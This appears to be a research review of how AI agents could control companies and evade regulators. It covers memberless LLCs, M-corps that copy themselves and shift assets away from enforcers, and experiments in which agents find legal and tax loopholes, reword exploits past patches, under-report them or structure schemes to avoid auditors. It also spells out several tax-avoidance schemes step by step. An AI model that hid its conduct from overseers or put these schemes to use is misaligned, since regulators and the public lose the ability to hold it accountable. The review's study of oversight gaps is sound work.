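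The experiment used fictitious customers and conducted its whole search by email, so an AI agent could repeat it today at almost no cost. But it measured offers, not completed purchases, and a company is of limited use until it has a bank account. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and many countries have since created ownership registers. Some jurisdictions still require little public disclosure. *Corporate FAQs*, a page from the Marshall Islands registry, advertises ready-made companies and states that companies do not have to list their officers, directors or shareholders in a public registry.

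### How software could control a company

A shell company normally has a person behind it, even if nobody can identify them, but an algorithmic entity would have no human controller. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no legal system had yet made an AI a legal person, meaning something that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own right. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software doesn't need that status, because it can control a company that already has it.

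Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners are called members. An operating agreement, which works as the company's private constitution, sets out how it makes decisions. The method has four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
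3. The founder transfers to the LLC the computers and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves the company.

The LLC then has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal force to the software's decisions. The software needn't be intelligent. A program that rents out computing power could run the company if someone has arranged for a lawyer to answer lawsuits, since a company that doesn't respond loses by default.

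The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects mainly to the last step. Scherer thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the law even if the wording allowed it. Bayern replies that business law has accepted odd structures before. Lawyers once regarded a company with a single owner as an abuse of a loophole, and now hardly anyone objects.

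Bayern also offers a way around the objection. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company now has a member, but no human belongs to either. American corporate law stops shares held in this circular way from voting, but most LLC laws contain no such rule. Another method keeps human members but requires so many approvals to change the operating agreement that, in practice, nobody can overrule the software.

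The method works if even one American state allows it, so Scherer could be right about the other 49. The state where a company is formed governs its internal affairs, and other states normally respect that. But the resulting company remains subject to ordinary regulation, and a state can go to court to dissolve it.

The memberless company in Bayern's argument may be less useful for hiding an AI agent than an ordinary company with a human owner. A founder who wants an agent to run a company can stay on as the owner and approve whatever it proposes. The agent then has much the same practical freedom as it would in a memberless company, and an overseer sees an ordinary company in a human's name. A memberless company would be more unusual and so more likely to attract attention, but it would leave no human for an overseer to question or punish.

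### Why governments might fail to police them

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and considers the result dangerous. LoPucki expects companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime, because they have no body to arrest and no fear of punishment. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to achieve an illegal goal and that then ceases to exist, which lets its creator avoid responsibility.

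LoPucki gives three reasons why governments could not simply ban software from controlling companies. One is dispersion, meaning that a ban would have to cover too many laws at once. LoPucki argues that software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and each government can ban this only in its own jurisdiction. Suppose 200 jurisdictions each have a 99 percent chance of passing an effective ban. If they decide independently, there is still an 87 percent chance that at least one will not pass one. The real odds may be worse because governments compete for the fees that companies pay to register. LoPucki predicts that this competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all".

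An AI agent that operates through a company needs only one permissive country, because both the agent and the company can move. The agent can run on servers almost anywhere, its assets can be electronic, and the company can often move its registration to another country without losing its property or contracts. If a government passes a ban, the company can re-register abroad before the ban takes effect and keep doing business in the original country as a foreign company.

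Detection fails because governments don't know who controls the companies they create. The person who files the papers often works for a service provider, and the listed director may take instructions from someone else. A government that can't identify the human who controls a company also can't tell whether any human does. LoPucki was writing mainly about the United States, where most states sold anonymous companies at the time. The shell-company experiment supports this part of the argument well.

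The argument about dispersion and mobility is weaker because it depends on how other countries treat companies from permissive places. A country that can't stop the Marshall Islands from registering a company can still refuse to let that company open a bank account or own a warehouse within its borders. American states rarely do this to one another, but banking supervisors did something close to it after BCCI. Such refusals also shut out honest foreign companies unless the country can tell them from the others, so LoPucki's case depends most heavily on detection.

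### Machine corporations that copy themselves

LoPucki imagined companies that move to escape regulation, while Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre are more worried about companies that multiply. Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Their November 2026 paper, *The Rights Monster*, opposes giving AI systems almost any legal rights. Part of it concerns companies run entirely by AI, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps.

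*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognizes organizations governed by rules in software, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group files court challenges at once. It also moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. By the time the regulator wins the case, the original company may have no assets left.

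Human-run groups do this too, but Hoel and Aguirre think M-corps would be harder to deter. A human manager who considers breaking a law has to weigh the risk of prison as well as a fine. An M-corp risks only a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent. They normally look at what employees wrote and knew, but the evidence of an M-corp's intent would be in the AI's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents.

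A ban on AI personhood, which at least four American states have, would not solve the problem because an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software. Hoel (2026) adds in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that such an AI would inherit the rights that companies have won over several centuries, including the right to spend money on American elections.

No group of companies has yet carried out this scenario. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies from another, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Victims could still sue some of the humans involved. Under a California law in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law helps most when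 the victim can identify the developer.

Two governments are considering laws that would make such companies easier to create. A draft bill in Delaware, where many American companies register, would allow AI agents to manage companies. It had cleared a legislative subcommittee by early December 2026 but was not yet law. Hoel and Aguirre describe the proposed entity as similar to a single-member LLC run entirely by an AI agent. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?*, an article for Aguirre's institute, that Argentina's President Javier Milei outlined "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. Markovic still described this as a proposal in December.

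Neither plan would necessarily make oversight worse. If Bayern is right, software can already control an American company without anyone having to declare it. A special legal form would at least identify AI-controlled companies on the register. But an agent with something to hide could still choose the ordinary form, so the register would mainly list companies whose AI control was disclosed willingly.

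### Why a company might stay in one place

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) also starts from the difficulty of telling AI agents apart, but proposes giving the agents companies as a remedy. When an agent causes harm, a court has to identify which one did it. This is difficult because a single task may involve many copies of several models, and some of those copies may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. If the court penalizes the wrong agent, the one responsible has no reason to change its behavior.

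One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court. AI agents run it, but identifiable humans must own it. The owner gives the A-corp's unique digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited powers to other agents. For example, it could let a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 on office supplies. An action without the certificate has no legal effect, so every valid contract can be traced to an A-corp and its owners.

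The more surprising claim is that A-corps would organize themselves into stable units. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and they would hold these through A-corps. A manager that shared its powers with an agent that had different goals would risk losing those resources. Managers would therefore check their subordinates carefully, and A-corps whose managers didn't would tend to run out of money. The surviving A-corps would have consistent goals and resources to protect. They would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce those resources, even if none of their agents cared about the law.

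This is a good reason to expect an AI-run company to be orderly internally, but a weaker reason to expect outsiders to see its structure easily. BCCI acted as a single entity, yet it presented its overseers with two banks and a confusing network of affiliates. An AI manager with firm control over its agents could move assets faster because it could rely on every part of the structure to cooperate.

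Limited liability gives an A-corp another reason to split its activity across legal entities. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and plans something with a 10 percent chance of causing $800,000 of damage. If it acts directly, its expected loss is $80,000. If it first puts $10,000 into a subsidiary that does the work, and the courts respect the separation, it can lose at most $10,000, and its expected loss is $1,000. Selection favors agents that protect their resources, and a subsidiary does so cheaply. The human owners would still be traceable, but would be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

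The proposal may survive this criticism if the law makes A-corps compulsory and courts treat subsidiaries under one manager as one company. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient. Their A-corp differs from the M-corp that Hoel and Aguirre fear because it has a human owner by design. Hoel and Aguirre also want an accountable human behind every company, but the two groups disagree about what would happen when that human gives it little attention. Arbel and colleagues think the company would still behave because its own assets are at stake, but that works only if the assets are still there when a court tries to seize them.

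Another argument is that governments already have ultimate power over any company. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) is mainly about whether a conscious AI with human-like rights could be subject to a compulsory off-switch, and it treats companies as the easy case. A state creates a company and can dissolve it by lawful process, so an off-switch for AI-run companies "is already in place".

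This is hard to dispute as a statement of law, and even Bayern agrees that a state could seek to dissolve a company without members. But that power belongs to the state that created the company. An American regulator can't dissolve a Marshall Islands company, although it can seize the company's American assets and ban it from doing business in the United States. Dissolving a company also leaves the software running, and the same program may already control a hundred other companies. Alexander and Simon show that governments would be allowed to dissolve these companies, but Hoel and Aguirre doubt that dissolving one would achieve much.

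### Whether moving costs less than pursuit

Most of this disagreement is about whether a group of companies can copy itself and move its assets more cheaply than overseers can pursue it. Suppose an AI-run company earns $50,000 a month from an illegal business and holds $200,000 in assets. An overseer eventually closes it and seizes any remaining assets, and the group pays for a replacement company. The group's gain from each company is what the company earned, minus the seized assets and the cost of the replacement.

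| Time until closure | Cost of replacement | Assets seized | Gain per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1,000 | None | $299,000 |
| 6 months | $20,000 | Half | $180,000 |
| 1 week | $1,000 | None | $11,500 |
| 1 week | $20,000 | None | −$7,500 |
| 1 week | $1,000 | Half | −$88,500 |

With these invented numbers, a fast overseer can remove the profit either by seizing half the assets or by making replacements twenty times as expensive, while a slow overseer can't remove it even by doing both. (These figures count a week as a quarter of a month.) Speed matters because the business makes money every day it stays open. BCCI stayed open for almost three years after its indictment in Florida, although it had far more to move than a few electronic balances.

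The protection a group gets from having many companies also depends on whether overseers can act against all of them at once. If overseers can close only 20 of its 1,000 companies a year, the group can replace them for $20,000 a year with little disruption. Having more companies gives no protection if a court can treat all 1,000 as a single business, but someone has to show that they belong together, which is the problem the tax office had with its register of similar firms.

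The cost of registering a company is probably a poor measure of how hard it is to replace one. Findley, Nielson and Sharman showed that it was easy to find someone willing to sell a company, but a working replacement also needs a bank account, suppliers and customers who trust it. A replacement for a company that sells medicines would also have to apply for a new license. An AI-run company that sells only digital services for cryptocurrency needs almost none of this. Hoel and Aguirre may therefore be right about some businesses, while Arbel and colleagues are right about companies that depend on a license or reputation.

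Researchers could repeat the shell-company experiment with AI agents, having them approach providers under controlled conditions and then try to open bank accounts, with each bank's headquarters informed in advance. This would measure how much time and money an agent needs to get from a first email to a company that can receive payments, which is part of what copying requires. If banks turned nearly all the agents away, copying would take much more time and money than the M-corp scenario assumes.

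Evidence on pursuit could come from sanctions, since ship owners who trade with sanctioned countries often hide behind shell companies. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Shipping Law Firm for Alleged Shadow Fleet Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a Panamanian law firm and five people who worked there, alleging that they had assisted Iranian shipping interests. The firm had allegedly registered the company that owned the cargo ship Gloris. Pursuing a firm that sets up companies could take much less work than pursuing each company. Researchers could check how long the firm's other clients took to find a new provider, and whether their ships stopped sailing in the meantime. If the ships were back under new owners within a few weeks, that would support Hoel and Aguirre's view, at least for businesses that don't need much trust.

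If Delaware or Argentina passes its law, researchers could also compare AI-run companies with human-run companies of the same age and size. If Arbel and colleagues are right, the AI-run companies should build up assets and last. In the M-corp scenario, they would hold few assets, have many sister companies and often disappear without paying court judgments against them. Researchers couldn't settle this from a company register alone, because the best-hidden groups would look like unrelated companies or companies with human managers. They would have to start from unpaid judgments and trace where the money went.

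## What optimizing agents have done in experiments

Most direct evidence about AI agents comes from simulations, in which researchers reward software for doing well under a set of rules and record the loopholes it finds. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such simulation, SocioHack, which contains 72 rule systems. A model trained with reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that real authorities had closed. But the model was not rewarded for making its conduct hard to follow, so SocioHack is better evidence that agents find loopholes than that they use complexity to hide what they do.

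### How SocioHack works

Thirty-two of the rule systems come from real regulations. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, then checked whether a model would find the loopholes again. One such loophole is the Texas two-step, in which an American company splits in two, leaves its legal liabilities with one half and puts that half into bankruptcy. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 are those rules set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so that a model can't simply rely on what it has read about real institutions.

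The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. It read a regulation and a list of points for different outcomes, then wrote a plan in prose. In the social media system, for example, a user earned one point per 1,000 views and lost 100 points if the platform suspended the account. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions the plan involved, what they led to and how many points they earned. Qwen had no access to the rules Gemini used to predict consequences, and nobody told it to look for loopholes.

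Training lasts ten rounds, with six plans in each. A plan that breaks the current rules gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six. Rewards for valid plans therefore range from about 0.5 to 2. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those that did better than the group's average.

After each round, Gemini writes a rule forbidding each successful exploit. Liu and colleagues call these rules patches. The next prompt lists all the patches so far, so the model has to find something else.

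### What training added

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that also used 60 plans per rule system but left the model unchanged. In repeated sampling, the model writes all 60 plans without any patches. In repeated prompting, the model sees the growing list of patches. In evolutionary search, a model combines and alters the best plans so far. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found and, for the real regulations, the share of its strategies that matched a known loophole.

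| Method | Real regulations | Strategies that matched | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On real regulations, training beat repeated sampling by 7.5 percentage points. In a system with ten known loopholes, such as the airline-ticket one, that is less than one extra loophole. With repeated sampling, the untrained model could already find more than half of the loopholes, perhaps partly because its pretraining data described them. That can't be the whole explanation, since repeated sampling did even better in the invented worlds.

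Training had more effect on how quickly the model found loopholes and how much it gained from them. The first five strategies from training covered 57 percent of the known loopholes, compared with 46 percent for repeated sampling. In the social media system, the best plan from repeated prompting scored 720 points, and the model reached about 25 times that score with training.

Training did not get the highest score on either kind of invented rule system. Liu and colleagues explain that each system's weaknesses are concentrated around the planted loophole, so a method that keeps adapting has little else to find. Training on the real regulations alone prepared the model better for the invented systems than training on those systems did. The best version trained on the regulations scored more than 15 points higher on both kinds of invented system, which would put it ahead of every method in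 the table. It was chosen from several versions saved during training, so the typical advantage was probably smaller.

Four other models given the same training found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes. The comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't show how many loopholes they would have found without the training.

### How plans outlived the patches

Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical systems. The model found 219 loopholes, from 12 in the rules on basketball salaries to 65 in those on airline tickets. The patches had an effect. Scores peaked early in most of the systems, and in four of the five, no plan passed in the final round. But many later plans, including some for drug patents and credit cards, kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and reworded it to fit the patches.

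Later plans could get around many patches because the patches forbade the visible form of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism. For example, a patch might forbid a drug company from paying a rival to delay selling a cheaper version of the company's drug. A later plan could comply by having the company overpay the rival for marketing advice during the months of the delay. The cheaper drug would still arrive late, but the plan would look like an ordinary service contract.

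This resembles concealment, because a plan earned a reward only if it passed a check against the patches. But mainly the wording changed, and a patch that banned any payment to a rival during the delay would have caught both versions. Liu and colleagues also tested the strategies from all the methods against five rounds of shared patches, closing the most common loophole each time. Strategies from training survived markedly longer than those from evolutionary search.

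Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the model's first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of loopholes it found. At the highest setting, an account suspension subtracted 2,000 points, so an exploit that avoided suspension became relatively more attractive. In the layer model of concealment, a larger fine similarly led the agent to add another layer. The SocioHack result is weaker evidence about deterrence in the real world, because SocioHack ranked the six plans against one another. Even if all six lost points, the least bad one still earned a reward, whereas a company facing ruinous fines can decide to do nothing.

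Adjustments to the training method did little better. In three of the systems, models recovered 70 percent of the loopholes under ordinary training and 57 percent under the most effective adjustment, which made their writing less random.

The model's own judgment was also a poor safeguard. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. It flagged loopholes with an obvious legal or ethical problem more reliably than those that relied on vague procedures or the interaction of several rules. It often refused when asked bluntly to hack a system, but almost never when asked to score as many points as possible. An overseer who relied on the model to refuse or to report its own exploits would therefore miss most of this conduct.

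### What SocioHack leaves open

The simulated regulator in SocioHack noticed every successful exploit and banned it with a patch before the next round. A plan too complicated for a human to follow therefore had no advantage over a simple one with the same score, so SocioHack doesn't test whether added structure makes detection less likely. The model also saw a list of the patches, so it knew exactly which routes the regulator had closed, which a real agent would often have to guess.

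One plan did include steps to avoid detection. Some travelers save money by booking a cheaper connecting flight and leaving the airport at the connection, which airlines forbid. The trained model recommended this, and advised the traveler to bring only hand luggage and not to link a frequent-flyer account to such bookings. Liu and colleagues interpret the frequent-flyer advice as a way around software that looks for skipped flights, but it may just repeat common travel tips. They could test this by removing the detection software from the simulation and seeing whether the advice disappeared.

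The model also did well on some rules about dividing companies and moving profits. It recovered 90 percent of the known loopholes in the bankruptcy rules, 80 percent in a set of rules on international tax, and 40 percent in a set on insider trading. This suggests that even a fairly small model can describe arrangements with several legal entities. Founding the companies and keeping their records in order is much harder than describing such an arrangement in a page of prose.

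The scores also depend heavily on Gemini, which simulated the consequences, counted the points, wrote the patches and judged which strategies matched a known loophole. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of its matching decisions against human labels, and 93 agreed. They also had two people review each of 64 training plans, and for 81 percent of the plans, both said Gemini had interpreted the actions reasonably.

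A trained model might also learn to write plans that the simulator favors without exploiting the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed Qwen pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would favor. Qwen was right only 54 percent of the time, which they take as evidence that its strategies exploit the rules themselves. This is only partial evidence, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to write plans that a judge favors even if the model can't identify them.

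### Tax schemes that evolved against auditors

An older line of research gave software a reason to avoid detection. Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms*, studied a real American tax scheme through a fictional Mr. Jones. Jones controls a partnership that owns a share of a second partnership, which in turn owns a hotel. The hotel is worth $200, but its tax basis, the value from which the tax office measures a gain, is only $120. If the second partnership simply sold the hotel, Jones would owe tax on a gain of about $79. The scheme avoids this in four steps:

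1. A family trust, also under Jones's control, buys the first partnership's share of the second for a promissory note, a written promise to pay $198 later.
2. Because the share has changed hands, tax law lets the second partnership raise the trust's part of the hotel's basis to $198.
3. The trust never pays the note, so the first partnership reports no gain.
4. The second partnership sells the hotel to an outsider for $200, and almost no taxable gain remains.

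Warner and colleagues searched for such schemes with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. Each run began with 5,000 sequences of trades and lasted ten generations. When sequences were scored only on the tax they saved, most successful runs found a cruder scheme than the real one. Jones bought the hotel from the partnership with a promissory note, never paid the note, and sold the hotel to the outsider. Any auditor would notice that Jones was on both sides of the first deal.

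The researchers then made the value of a scheme depend on detection as well:

value = tax saved × (1 − audit score)

The audit score adds up weights for suspicious trades, so a scheme that saves $79 is worth only $39.50 if it contains one trade with a weight of 0.5. When Warner and colleagues flagged deals between closely linked entities and swaps of property for promissory notes, the crude schemes almost disappeared, and the number of runs that found the four-step scheme rose to nearly 20 in 100. More than 80 runs ended without a scheme that removed the whole tax, so the audits reduced avoidance as well as pushing some of it into a less visible form.

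This experiment comes close to showing engineered complexity. The four-step scheme uses a trust and a special tax rule that the crude scheme doesn't need, and it spread because it avoided the flags. The researchers had created the trust and both partnerships in advance, though, so the algorithm could choose trades between them but could not add an entity.

In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) let audit rules evolve alongside tax schemes. For 100 generations, 100 schemes faced 100 auditors, each a set of audit weights. Auditors scored higher the more suspicion they placed on schemes that saved a lot of tax. When no audit rule could detect the four-step scheme, it appeared in 34 percent of runs and then came to dominate. When the rules covered every profitable trick, the schemes stayed unprofitable. In a third experiment, each auditor had to ignore one kind of trade,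 as if short of staff. Schemes kept shifting to whatever most auditors were ignoring, and they spread faster than the auditors adapted.

Hemberg and colleagues mention real American partnership structures with as many as 100 tiers and 100,000 partners. When they added two more partnerships to their own simulation, the algorithm found a version of the scheme that worked in the taller structure. It never found a version in which the trust bought a share further up the chain, but such a version would have saved no tax. Because the researchers added the extra tiers themselves, the experiment shows that the search could use them, but not that it would have created them.

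*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), an MIT thesis, replaced both sides with language models. One model, a tax planner, generated transactions to reduce both tax and suspicion, while the other, an auditor, wrote patterns for detecting avoidance. The planner consistently found the four-step scheme and discovered more effective variants, and the advantage moved back and forth between the two models. Of the experiments discussed here, this is the closest to a language model learning to hide. But because the planner pursued both goals at once, a more effective variant may have saved more tax without being harder to detect.

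### Income that moved between years

Agents in the AI Economist, a simulated economy, learned to avoid tax without concealing anything. They gather materials, build things and pay tax on what they earn, while another AI system sets the tax rates, and both the agents and that system learn by reinforcement learning. *The AI Economist* (2020) reports that when tax rates fell as income rose, agents learned to lower their tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

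Suppose the tax is 40 percent on the first $50 of yearly income and 10 percent on the rest. An agent that earns $50 in each of two years pays $20 a year, or $40 in total. If it earns $100 in the first year and nothing in the second, it pays $20 on the first $50 and $5 on the rest, so changing only the timing of its income cuts its total tax by $15, to $25.

The system that set the taxes could respond to the agents' timing trick. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also called *The AI Economist*, found that the system's tax policies still did better than the alternatives they tested. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this result assumes agents can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. An agent that could found a company or hide part of its income might have done either. The trick is still useful evidence because the agents learned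 it from reward alone, as the purchasing agent in the earlier example learned to split its orders.

### Loopholes in real tax codes

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, let a search algorithm create companies. They translated parts of American, European and Bermudian law into formal rules and started with one American company that owned a patent. The algorithm could add subsidiaries, license the patent from one company to another, or transfer it once. It scored each arrangement by profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the companies. Language models helped only with translating the rules, not with the search.

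Some of the most profitable arrangements matched the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a scheme that saved multinational companies billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020. In this scheme, an Irish company managed from Bermuda owns a patent and licenses it to a Dutch company, which licenses it to companies elsewhere. In the simulation, a company can pay 90 percent of its revenue for a license. A German company that earns $300 million can therefore pay $270 million to the Dutch company, which passes $243 million to the Irish one. Only $30 million stays in Germany, and most of the rest goes to the Irish company, where it is hardly taxed.

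This shows that software can build a structure of companies in several countries when the structure is profitable, but not that it would build one to hide, because the simulation had no auditor. Each extra step had a cost, so the algorithm always scored the shorter of two routes to the same structure higher. Fratrič and colleagues note that real tax planners sometimes add unnecessary steps as camouflage. The same search might do this if its score included the risk of detection and a step lowered the expected penalty by more than it cost.

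Language models can also look for loopholes in legal texts. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax strategies and broke them into steps. They gave models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax lawyer judged that 11 of 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers removed a single step from a known strategy, newer models restored the missing step at most about half the time.

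One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. A taxpayer joins an investment fund with other people, and the fund makes two opposite bets. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund, and one bet loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss to deduct. The others then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 percent, and the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer now has a $90 loss but only $10 of taxable gain, although the fund has broken even. Like the financial products that got around banking rules, the strategy uses ordinary legal parts in an unusual order.

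The models were much worse at recognizing a bad strategy. Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work. OpenAI's o3 still rated 12 of the altered strategies viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 20 viable. An agent with this weakness might build a complicated arrangement that fails at the first audit, and it might also be a poor auditor of other agents.

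Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether models could find unknown flaws in the law that would cause immediate and serious disruption. Their example is Australia's 2017 crisis, which began when politicians realized that an old constitutional ban on dual citizens applied to sitting members of parliament, and took about 18 months to resolve. Lawyers made small changes to existing laws, such as narrowing a definition so that a later prohibition no longer covered the conduct it was meant to stop. Models received the original and altered versions and had to identify the problems the changes created.

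The best of six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7 percent, and the others scored lower. These scores are far below those in SocioHack, partly because each legal puzzle accepted one answer, while SocioHack gave a model 60 attempts per rule system and counted every known loophole that any attempt matched. The models in both legal studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

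### Whether any agent added structure to hide

None of these results is a clear case of an AI agent adding companies, steps or instruments because they lowered its chance of detection. The tax algorithm that responded to auditors couldn't create companies, and there was no auditor in the experiment where an algorithm did create them. The evidence that agents can find and use complicated arrangements is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would choose complexity in order to hide.

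Researchers could test whether agents build complex structures to escape oversight by training one to run a lending business in which it may found companies for a small fee. In one version of the experiment, a monitor would check each company's loans separately, and in the other it would add them up by owner. Everything else, including the reward and the penalty for a breach, would stay the same. If agents used an average of eight companies in the first version and one in the second, the extra seven would count as engineered complexity. If they used three in both, those companies would probably serve some other purpose.

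Agents have also behaved harmfully outside simulations. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Deliberate tests can be hard to interpret because models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may exploit a loophole because it thinks the situation is a game.

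Test awareness is less of a problem for studying how training produces a habit, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful trick whatever the model believes about its surroundings. It is more serious when researchers want to know whether a finished model would hide its conduct from a real overseer. They could compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but if it mentioned a test in 95 of 100 runs, the second group would have only five runs.

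## Detecting complexity that serves to hide

Researchers who train an agent can change its monitor and see whether the extra companies disappear. An overseer in the real world usually sees only the finished structure, which may have an honest explanation. For example, the twelve lenders could be left over from twelve acquisitions. Accounting researchers have the same difficulty with company reports that are hard to read. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* lists six studies in which managers added complexity to give investors more detail and five in which they added it to keep investors from understanding.

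### Complexity without an honest excuse

An experiment can remove every honest reason for complexity, so that only the wish to hide is left. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes such an experiment, in which 294 people played a guessing game for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer paired the players and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose a report of any length from 1 to 20. A report of length 1 was the number itself. For a longer one, the computer generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could show either 3 or, for example, 7, −9, 4, 10 and −9. The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

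Long reports shouldn't help senders if receivers reason perfectly. A sender with a 10 would show it plainly. Receivers would then know that a long report never contains a 10, so a sender with a 9 would have reason to show it plainly too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number except 1, where the sender gains nothing by being clear.

The players behaved differently. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72 percent of senders chose reports of at least 15 numbers. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72 percent chose five or fewer. Long reports helped senders because receivers guessed too high. For reports of 16 to 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.6 and the average guess was 4.2. Receivers learned the true number after every round, and their guesses improved but were still too high in the second half of the game.

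Most receivers knew that a long report was bad news. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards for the average number behind the longest reports, their answers averaged 2.5, which was too low. Only 12.6 percent of the players overestimated it. But many of those who took an arithmetic test thought they had done better than they had, and a model of the guesses fitted best when it included this overconfidence. A receiver who hurriedly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom write long reports, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum and guesses 7.

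So an overseer can believe that complicated proposals are usually worse and still misjudge a particular one. Software would make no mistakes in this game, which only requires addition. Software is less reliable with legal structures. The language models, for example, approved tax strategies that could no longer work.

Length was a useful signal here because senders had no reason to write long reports except to hide their numbers. Even so, senders with middling numbers wrote long reports about a third of the time, and some senders with low numbers reported them plainly. An overseer who judged reports by length alone would have mistaken some middling numbers for low ones and missed some low ones.

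### A benchmark from people with nothing to hide

Real companies have honest reasons for complexity, so an overseer needs to know how complicated a company would be if it were hiding nothing. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, found such a benchmark in quarterly earnings calls, where managers present results and then answer analysts' questions. The analysts' language serves as the benchmark because they discuss the same business as the managers but have little reason to be obscure.

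The study measures how complex language is with the fog index, which roughly estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The index is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. If sentences average 20 words and 15 percent of the words are that long, the index is 14. Bushee and colleagues predict each manager's index from the analysts' index and from measures of how complicated the business is. They treat the predicted part as information and the rest as obfuscation. If the predicted index is 14 and the manager's actual index is 17, the obfuscation is 3 points.

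The study covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011 (Arnold, 2018). Bushee and colleagues checked their split between obfuscation and information against information asymmetry, which is high when some traders know much more than others. Asymmetry was higher when there was more obfuscation and lower when there was more information. Arnold reports that obfuscation reduced liquidity by up to 12 percent, so trades moved the share price more. Managers of poorly performing companies generally mixed obfuscation and information, so a test that counted all their difficult language as hiding would have been wrong about much of it.

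A later study, *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, applied the method to almost 30,000 calls between 2006 and 2016. Obfuscation predicted weaker earnings growth in the following year, and informative complexity predicted stronger growth. This makes it more likely that the method detects a motive, because managers often know that bad news is coming before others do. Analysts changed their forecasts in the right direction in both cases. Investors reacted to obfuscation immediately but were slow to reward informative complexity, so a company with honest reasons for being complicated may be undervalued at first.

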